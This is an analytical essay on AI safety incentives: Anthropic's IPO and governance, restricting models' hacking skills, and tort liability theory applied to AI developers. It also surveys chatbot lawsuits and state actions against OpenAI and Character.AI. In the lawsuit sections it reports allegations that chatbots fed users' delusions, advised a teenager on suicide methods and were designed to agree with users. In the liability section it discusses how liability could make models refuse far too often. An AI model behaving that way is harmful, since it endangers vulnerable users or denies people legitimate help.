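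Fortune reports that Anthropic's reputation for safety wins it large customers. This fits the same pattern if those customers mainly want a model that won't embarrass them or leak their data, but they also care a great deal about how well it works. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers that growth slow by the company's standards and attributes the slowness largely to unpopular Anthropic models and an impressive one from OpenAI. That is one commentator's reading, but it suggests that a reputation for safety doesn't protect a company from a competitor's better product.

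Some customers want fewer limits on how they use AI. The US government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. Anthropic has warned investors that other customers might delay purchases because of the dispute.

### Two models with restricted hacking skills

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public is a better test of restraint than a promise, because the company had a finished product to sell. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released a similar model about two months later, so it gave up only part of a valuable lead.

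The restriction also protected companies that matter to Anthropic's business. Launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft would have been among the first to suffer from a wave of attacks. When the likely victims include large companies that buy AI or invest in it, a developer has a commercial reason to protect them, which also protects other users of the same software. This incentive does not protect people from risks that threaten no large company.

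In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot chose to remove material about cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

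Few customers would pay extra for a model with less knowledge of hacking, and security firms might pay less, so reducing that knowledge looks more like an ethical limit than most safety work does. Moonshot apparently gave up little by doing so, since the model led an independent ranking of models that anyone can download in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid trouble with governments. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, so the company slowed the growth of the danger but did not stop it.

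### What Anthropic's share price can reveal

Investors had unusually blunt warnings about the dangers of AI before they bought shares in Anthropic. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept building (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

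Anthropic repeated the warning in its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the prospectus stated that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company shared this concern. The section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the section has little about the risks to people other than investors, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them.

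On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. The price rose 17% on the first day. It closed at $88.91 the next day (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), and by 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price.

Investors who buy Anthropic's shares have not necessarily examined the risk of extinction and dismissed it. If everyone died, the shares would be worthless, but so would government bonds, farmland and every other company. A selfish investor who believes there is a 10% chance of this therefore needs to compare only what each investment would be worth if humanity survives. Refusing to buy the shares would not make the investor noticeably safer either. People who expected the world to end soon might save less, but that would affect the price of all investments, not Anthropic's shares in particular.

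Share prices are better suited to measuring the risk of smaller disasters, after which there would still be courts, customers and other companies to invest in. But even these risks are hard to infer from a share price. A 1% chance of a lawsuit that wipes out the company should lower its share price by about 1%, which nobody could detect in a share that rose 17% in a day. Some buyers also had other motives. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Broadcom about $1 billion, and both gain when Anthropic grows because they supply it with computing power or equipment.

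### Public benefit corporations

The law usually expects company directors to serve the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives this purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors can therefore turn down profitable work for the sake of others without breaching their duty to shareholders.

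The law permits restraint but rarely requires it. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors meet the duty to balance these interests if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million would buy about 24,000 Anthropic shares, so a modest investment fund could sue, but a person harmed by one of Anthropic's models could not unless they owned that many shares. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes Anthropic's freedom under its filing as "wiggle room".

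The allocation of votes may matter more than the legal form. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally chooses a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports Anthropic's warning that shareholders might find it hard to replace directors and managers. This arrangement weakens the Financial Times column's prediction that investors will remove an executive they find too cautious. It also makes restraint depend on the founders, who, according to Mowshowitz, can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

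Investors could still pay less for the shares because of this arrangement, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested some might. Nobody can measure such a discount, because no otherwise identical company with an ordinary structure exists to compare Anthropic with.

Anthropic's suppliers may limit its freedom more than its shareholders do. It has committed roughly $750 billion to $800 billion to computing, and some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the share sale at $131 billion, and Zinner reports that the sale and a simultaneous private one added about $117 billion. The total is about a third of its computing commitments. The payments are spread over years, and revenue will cover part of them, but a long pause would reduce revenue while the payments remained due. In 2023 Anthropic promised to plan its finances so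 that it could afford to pause.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei's "race to the top" requires responsible practices to bring a company enough customers, staff or goodwill to outweigh what it loses by adopting them. The two-company game from earlier shows how large the reward must be. Going fast gained a company 19.4 if its rival was cautious and 18.4 if its rival was fast. A company would therefore be cautious whatever its rival did if caution earned it a bonus of more than 19.4, which is nearly a fifth of the prize of 100. But a practice that hardly slows a company down needs only a small reward.

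The best evidence for Amodei's claim concerns these cheaper practices. In October 2026 Anthropic opened itself to independent criticism by giving staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. About a month later its main competitor, OpenAI, announced agreements for METR and three other organisations to work inside the company, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. OpenAI may have been planning this already, and politicians were discussing laws that would require it, so imitation is only one possible explanation.

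Rivals also joined Amodei's call for a slowdown in September (The Business Times, *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, 2026), but agreeing with a proposal is much easier than slowing down. Anthropic has not offered to slow down alone, apart from its short waiting period and a delay to one training run. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown unless the whole industry takes part.

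Companies can also weaken their safety commitments when rivals do, as OpenAI's clause about careless rivals allows. Anthropic told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Amodei wants a legal limit on how fast AI improves AI.

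## Liability as a price on harm

Customers seldom pay a developer to protect third parties, but courts can make the developer compensate third parties it harms. Economists use a simple model to work out how much a developer will spend on safety if it expects to pay for harm, and when it will spend too little.

### The cheapest total

The economist Steven Shavell did much to develop the model. A company spends an amount x on precaution, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm H, the expected harm is p(x) multiplied by H. The best choice for the company and its potential victims together is the one that minimises the total cost:

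x + p(x)H

Suppose a developer's new AI model could cause an accident that would do $1,000 million of damage to strangers, and the developer can choose among four levels of testing. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Spending on precaution | Risk of accident | Expected harm | Total cost | Developer's cost if one accident in five leads to payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 20 |
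| 20 | 5% | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| 45 | 2% | 20 | 65 | 49 |
| 70 | 1.5% | 15 | 85 | 73 |

The total is lowest when spending is $45 million. Raising spending by $25 million, from $20 million to $45 million, prevents $30 million of expected harm. Another $25 million would prevent only $5 million more, so the best choice still leaves a 2% risk.

Without liability, the developer's only cost is its spending on precaution, so it spends nothing. If it is strictly liable and always pays, it bears the total cost, so it spends $45 million. As the law professor Gabriel Weil told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, liability's main advantage over regulation is that the government doesn't need to know which precautions would make a system safe.

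### When most harm goes unpaid

The last column of the table shows what happens if only one accident in five leads to payment. The developer then does best by spending nothing. It causes $100 million of expected harm and expects to pay $20 million of it.

People harmed by AI may often go uncompensated. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's. In the earlier numerical example, a strictly liable developer will spend the right amount only if at least 83% of accidents lead to payment. Between 40% and 83% it spends $20 million, and below 40% it spends nothing.

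Courts could correct this by multiplying the damages. If one accident in five leads to payment, a court that awards five times the harm brings the developer's expected costs back to $100, $70, $65 and $85 million, and the developer again chooses to spend $45 million on precaution. But the court has to know what fraction of accidents lead to payment. If half did and the court still multiplied by five, the developer would expect to pay two and a half times the harm. It would still spend $45 million on precaution, but its expected cost would rise from $65 million to $95 million, and it would abandon a product worth $80 million.

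American courts can already award punitive damages on top of compensation, but they rarely use them as a multiplier of this kind. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, explains that judges dislike punitive awards many times larger than the compensation. Victims must also usually prove malice or recklessness, so harm that is merely hard to trace doesn't qualify. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the malice or recklessness requirement, and would also use punitive damages to deter catastrophes too large for any company to pay for.

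A developer can also influence how often it has to pay. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ramakrishnan, compares two ways of releasing a model. If customers use it on the developer's servers, the developer can keep records of what they do. If anyone can download it, the victims of a cyberattack will struggle to prove which model the attackers used. In the example, paying for one accident in five instead of every one would save the developer $45 million, while expected harm would rise from $20 million to $100 million.

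The same incentive can discourage developers from researching a model's dangers, because a record of known risks helps people who sue. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying in AI, where outsiders depend on developers to discover many of the risks. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to investigate or disclose the harm it did.

### Care under the two rules

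Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays no damages. The next table compares the developer's expected costs, again in millions of dollars, under strict liability and two versions of negligence, one in which the court requires $45 million of precaution and one in which it accepts $20 million because other companies spend that much. In all three cases, every accident leads to a claim, and a careless developer pays for the whole harm.

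| Spending on precaution | Strict liability | Negligence, $45 million required | Negligence, $20 million required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| 45 | 65 | 45 | 45 |
| 70 | 85 | 70 | 70 |

If the court requires the right amount, both rules produce the same care. If it requires only $20 million, the developer spends $20 million and the risk is 5% instead of 2%. Courts often look to industry practice when they decide what is reasonable, so if companies cut safety to keep up with one another, the legal standard could fall too.

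To set a negligence standard correctly, a court needs to know which precautions were available, what each cost and how much each reduced the risk. Under strict liability, it needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was, so Weil concludes that strict liability is easier to apply. Juries will misjudge the harm in some cases, but Weil told Filan that this matters little if their errors aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

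Strict liability also gives developers a reason to invent precautions. Suppose a new technique would cost $10 million on top of the $45 million and cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%. It would prevent $15 million of expected harm, so a strictly liable developer would want it. Under negligence, a developer that already meets the standard pays no damages, so it would gain nothing from the technique. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that strict liability gives the clearer incentive here, but point out that a negligence suit can still punish a company for ignoring precautions that most of its rivals take.

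Negligence has an advantage over strict liability when some victims go unpaid, because a developer that meets the standard avoids all damages instead of just reducing them. In the example, the developer will spend $45 million if at least half of accidents lead to payment, while under strict liability at least 83% must. This advantage shrinks if courts require proof that the carelessness caused the injury, as they generally do. If a developer that spent $20 million had to pay only for the accidents that proper care would have prevented, the threshold would return to 83%.

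Proving carelessness is also expensive, so fewer victims may sue. Ramakrishnan proposes easing this burden when a model has clearly malfunctioned, such as when it encourages a user to commit suicide. The jury could then infer negligence from the model's behaviour without hearing expert testimony about how the developer tested it.

### How much to build and release

The two rules differ more in how much of a dangerous activity they allow. After a developer spends $45 million on precaution, $20 million of expected harm remains. Under strict liability the developer pays for that harm too, so releasing the model costs it $65 million. Under negligence the strangers bear the harm, and the developer pays only $45 million. A developer that could earn $55 million from the model would therefore release it under negligence, even though the total cost is still $65 million.

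In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver who hits someone with a large car. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver needed such a large vehicle. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly, asking whether a developer ran the usual tests but not whether it should have released a system that nobody fully understands. He would therefore apply strict liability to advanced AI, as courts do to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers.

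Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find that releasing a product was itself careless. In a 2014 case against the drug company Wyeth, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a manufacturer breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

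But a drug that nobody should take is an extreme case. The model in the example is useful, carefully tested and only slightly too dangerous to release, so a jury may well find its release reasonable. Weil's concern is more convincing for releases like this than for obviously reckless ones.

Strict liability can cause the opposite error, because developers don't capture all the benefits of their products. Suppose the same model would bring other people $30 million of benefits that the developer can't charge for. Its total benefit is then $85 million against a cost of $65 million, so it should be released. But a strictly liable developer would weigh that cost against only its own $55 million and hold the model back. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci address this problem with a formula under which a firm that captures only part of the benefit should bear only part of the harm.

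This is Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence. A general-purpose model produces many benefits of this kind, and its developer decides how it handles a vast number of questions. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses information about medicine doses for self-harm, the developer may make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

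Weil proposes keeping liability strict and having the government subsidise AI work that benefits others. Shavell has made the same argument about dangerous activities in general. Ramakrishnan objects that even a generously subsidised developer would save money by having its model refuse the question about doses. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which a legislature is unlikely to manage. This objection is strong for everyday uses of a chatbot but weaker for decisions about whether to release a model, which a subsidy could change.

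### Centrepiece or gap-filler

In May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law, the law under which people sue for most injuries other than a broken contract, should play a supporting role in AI governance. They argued that it already applied to AI developers and could fill the gap until legislators introduced proper regulation. It would remain useful afterwards, because many separate courts are harder for an industry to influence than one agency, and the threat of lawsuits gives companies another reason to obey safety rules. But van der Merwe and colleagues would probably prefer regulation if they had to choose between the two.

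One of their reasons is that courts are slow. A case can take years or decades, and most cases end in a settlement that creates no precedent. Another is that a developer responds to liability according to its own estimate of the risk. If the developer in the first table believed that every risk was a tenth of its true size, it would expect costs of 10, 25, 47 and 71.5, so it would spend nothing. The most overconfident companies would therefore release the most dangerous models, even if victims could always collect damages.

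Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece because it deals directly with external harm, which he considers the main problem. He contrasted AI with climate change, where economists can estimate the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide well enough to tax it, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he expects the risk of each decision to be too obscure to tax, but he thinks victims can more often trace the harm to a particular system.

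Regulators also have to estimate the risk when they decide how strict to be, before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury has at least seen how the system failed. Weil also argues that rules are good at enforcing established precautions, but that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe.

Weil relies on legislation to deal with slow courts and overconfident developers. Legislators could announce the liability rules in advance, because companies change their behaviour as soon as they expect to pay damages. They could also require developers of dangerous models to buy insurance, so that an insurer, which would be more cautious, would have to approve the risk. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself could not deploy its model. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. The two sides are closer than the words "centrepiece"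 and "gap-filler" suggest, since both want legislators to change the law before a disaster.

Weil also concedes that liability gives developers too little incentive to do safety research that benefits everyone. A developer that discovers a better safety technique reduces its own damages, but its rivals can copy the technique for free. If the research costs $30 million and would save each of five developers $10 million in damages, it is worth doing, but none of them will do it alone. Weil suggests supporting such research through prizes, public subsidies and private philanthropy instead.

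Weil is also unsure that liability would stop a race between developers. Suppose the $45 million programme in the first table takes so long that the developer loses another $10 million of business to a rival. The programme's expected cost is now $75 million, so the developer chooses the $20 million programme, which has an expected cost of $70 million. The lost business is no loss to society, because the rival gains it, but it still makes the developer less careful. Strict liability reduces the danger, but not to the right level. Weil suggests that international coordination and exemptions from competition law may also be needed.

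Ramakrishnan's view has changed as AI has advanced. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In the 2026 article he writes that such capabilities are now emerging, and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

### Medical implants and the cost of caution

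The most common objection to strong liability is that it discourages useful work. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) gives an example from American medical implants. In the 1980s, Vitek was the country's leading maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons then discovered that the joints were breaking up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990.

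Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Each implant contained about five cents' worth, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from the product in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. It stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In a survey of suppliers, about 60% were unwilling to serve implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason.

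To measure the effect, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw implants, as well as breast implants, which had caused a similar wave of lawsuits. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, there were about 0.56 fewer implant patents a year in each narrow category of technology than the 1.54 otherwise expected, a drop of 36%. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. This suggests that the loss of suppliers contributed to the drop, not just a fall in demand from worried patients.

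In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not subtract the benefit of any injuries patients avoided.

The study shows that liability can do serious damage, but the liability DuPont faced was very different from the price in Shavell's model. No court found that DuPont had caused the harm, and its legal defense costs did not depend on any precaution it could have taken. A company that can avoid a huge expense only by leaving the market will leave, however useful its product is.

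Lawsuits against the makers of faulty devices had a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. But applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, other product categories were unaffected, and the companies did not patent less. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones.

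Two earlier studies suggest that liability can encourage innovation. In the 1980s, large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. Later, in states that reduced doctors' liability, inventors patented fewer medical devices, presumably because doctors had less reason to want safer ones. Together with the 2024 study, these results count against the idea that liability generally stifles new technology, though they don't prove that more liability is always better.

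Galasso and Luo warn that the AI industry could repeat the implant makers' experience, because large companies supply general-purpose technology to many small ones. If a small company builds a faulty medical assistant on a frontier developer's model and then goes bankrupt, injured patients may sue the developer, as Vitek's patients sued DuPont. But frontier developers make much of their money from their models and can test them, monitor how customers use them and withdraw them. An exemption as broad as the one Congress gave plastic suppliers would remove liability from the companies best able to prevent the harm.

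## What courts and legislatures have done about AI harm

Liability restrains a developer only to the extent that injured people can collect. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion after it had downloaded pirated copies of about 500,000 books, one of the largest sums an AI company has agreed to pay to outsiders. Their claim was unusually strong because copyright law generally sets damages of at least $750 per work, so they did not have to prove a loss, and because they could show which company had copied which books.

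Families who blame a chatbot for a death have neither advantage. By early December 2026, no leading case of this kind had reached a jury. The companies have argued that a chatbot is not a product, that its words are protected speech, that something else caused the death, and that the user had agreed to terms ruling out such claims.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. According to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary for law students, he had just asked the chatbot whether it wanted him to come home, and it had answered yes. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, where the founders had worked on the underlying technology.

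American law makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, while a business that provides a service is normally liable only if it was negligent. Character.AI argued that its app was a service. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

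The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between design and content illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That isn't true of a missing age check, which has nothing to do with what the characters say. But it is true when a company trains a chatbot to agree with its users, because that design choice consists entirely of words. Many complaints about chatbots are of this sort.

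Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Goldman fears that this could make any developer strictly liable for whatever other companies build on its model, which would lead developers to stop letting others use their models. Galasso and Luo warned of a similar danger after studying the suppliers of medical implants. But Garcia alleged that Google had done much more than supply a component, saying that the model was invented at Google and that Google was substantially involved in building it into the app.

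Other judges may disagree with Conway because courts have usually treated software as a service, as Ayanian points out in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. A family that loses this argument can still sue for negligence, but must prove that the company was careless.

### Whether its words are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits both the government's power to punish speech and lawsuits over speech. Character.AI argued that the amendment gave its users a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Judge Conway said she was "not prepared" at that stage of the case to hold that the output was speech.

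This part of the ruling drew the most criticism. Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real question is whose speech they are. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also calls the decision a mistake. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech organisation FIRE calls the judge's analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. For example, American courts have rejected lawsuits blaming suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons.

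Those precedents fit chatbots imperfectly because a song is the same for every listener, while a chatbot can spend months answering one unhappy teenager. A therapist who gave a patient the same answers as the chatbot could not defeat a malpractice suit by arguing that they were only words. So a court could accept that chatbot output is speech and still hold the company responsible for some of it.

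In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no appeal court will decide the question in her case. Her case leaves only a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which other courts do not have to follow. OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defense in a suit by a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

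OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. This defence looks weaker because ChatGPT writes its own answers.

### Who caused the harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that the chatbot advised him on methods and offered to help write a suicide note. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI guarded against claims that copyright holders could easily bring but did not take the same precaution for self-harm,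 where the law was less certain.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company responded that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

An earlier history of suicidal thoughts would not by itself defeat the claim. In California, a defendant's conduct only has to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, so a death can have several legal causes. But the jury would still have to judge whether the chatbot's answers made a real difference to the boy, and nobody can know what would have happened without them.

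The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a court ordered twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT, including the Raines', to proceed together in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the judge was still appointing lead lawyers for the families. More families sued in October, and their lawyers expect the new cases to join the group.

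When the victim is someone other than the chatbot's user, the direct cause of the harm is usually another person's crime. The estates of a mother and her son have filed separate suits, hers in state court and his in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT fed the son's delusions until he killed her and then himself. In the Florida State University shooting case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

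That defence is harder to use if the company did know something. In April 2026, seven families of victims of a school shooting in Canada sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports their allegation that the company decided not to tell the police about the killer's violent exchanges with ChatGPT. Since the 1970s, Californian courts have required therapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. If a court imposed a similar duty on chatbot companies, they would have a reason to report dangerous users. But if the duty applied only to what a company already knew, they would also have a reason to monitor users less.

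### What the terms of service exclude

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" and other improper use of ChatGPT (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*). Its terms forbid teenagers from using the service without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from using it for self-harm. The company also relied on clauses that limit its liability (*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). OpenAI's consumer terms have capped that liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater, which comes to $240 for someone paying $20 a month.

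Such clauses give OpenAI much less protection in a case about a death than they appear to. In California, a seller generally cannot use a contract to escape strict liability for injuries from a defective product, and minors can cancel most contracts they make. Manufacturers also have to allow for foreseeable misuse, such as teenagers using a chatbot without asking their parents. The clauses offer more protection against an adult who loses money by following bad tax advice, but little against strangers, who never agreed to them.

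### Lawsuits by the states

A state can avoid some of these obstacles. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe, particularly for children, when they were not. They say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

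Because these are mainly claims of deception under consumer protection laws, the states generally do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Customers' agreements with OpenAI do not bind the states either. But this approach mostly punishes companies for what they tell the public, so a developer could reduce its legal risk by promising less. The states cite, among other things, OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they could not do if the company had never made that pledge.

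The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That restriction would go far beyond making OpenAI pay for harm, and a consumer protection court may well be reluctant to order it.

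OpenAI replied to the eight states' lawsuit that it has built strong protections for young users and wants rules for the entire industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, although 42 attorneys general from both parties took part in the litigation against Meta that began in 2023.

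Florida sued OpenAI in June, naming Sam Altman personally and calling ChatGPT a defective product. British Columbia sued in September, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also sued. Kentucky sued Character.AI earlier in the year, and the company announced its bankruptcy in October, according to Futurism.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

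The best indication of what a jury might do in an AI case comes from a lawsuit over social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that using Instagram and YouTube as a child had left her anxious and depressed. ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reports that the jurors voted 10 to 2 that Meta and YouTube had known their designs were dangerous and had failed to warn users. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal.

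Her lawyers concentrated on features such as endless scrolling because Section 230 protects the companies from claims about what users post. Conway made a similar distinction in Garcia's case. The jury also accepted that the apps had harmed her, even though experts disagree about what social media addiction is and the companies had blamed other causes. That finding is encouraging for families suing over chatbots, who have to win a similar argument about causation.

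The $6 million Los Angeles verdict was about a quarter of an hour of Meta's 2025 revenue, so one such verdict is no deterrent, but thousands of similar cases are pending. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion, equal to 3,000 verdicts of that size, to settle claims by nearly every state. A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before the Los Angeles verdict, which implies at least 75,000 violations at that state's maximum of $5,000 each.

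Goldman told the ABA Journal that appeal courts could reduce or overturn the verdicts. Causation is still in dispute in the next round of Californian trials. The two sides have argued about whether jurors should hear of domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

As part of its August settlement, Meta agreed to stronger safety measures for children, and Levy reports that it quickly urged competitors to adopt similar ones. Liability can therefore lead a company to support rules for its whole industry.

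### Whether the lawsuits changed the products

Character.AI and OpenAI have both changed their products for minors since the lawsuits began:

| Date | Company | Change for minors | Shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Less sexual and suggestive content; for all users, notices about a suicide helpline and long sessions | Garcia sued that month |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families sued |
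| March 2025 | Character.AI | Activity reports for parents | No new event, but the lawsuits continued |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with alerts if a teenager seems in acute distress | The Raines sued; federal regulators opened an inquiry |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No more open-ended chats for under-18s | California passed a chatbot law |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates users' ages and applies stricter settings to probable minors | Seven more lawsuits in November |
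| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards | Florida sued; other states sent a subpoena |

The lawsuits clearly affected the timing of some changes. OpenAI published a plan for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and said recent tragedies had led it to share the plan then. But the lawsuit also put Adam Raine's conversations in newspapers around the world, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI was more worried about a jury or about parents. A lawsuit that frightens parents has an effect even if it never leads to damages.

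Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors probably owes more to politics than to the lawsuits against the company. It announced the ban on 29 October 2025, the day after two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Two weeks earlier, California had passed a companion chatbot law that lets people injured by violations of it sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Character.AI attributed its decision partly to news reports and questions from regulators. It did not mention the lawsuits, although a company in litigation has good reason not to credit its opponents.

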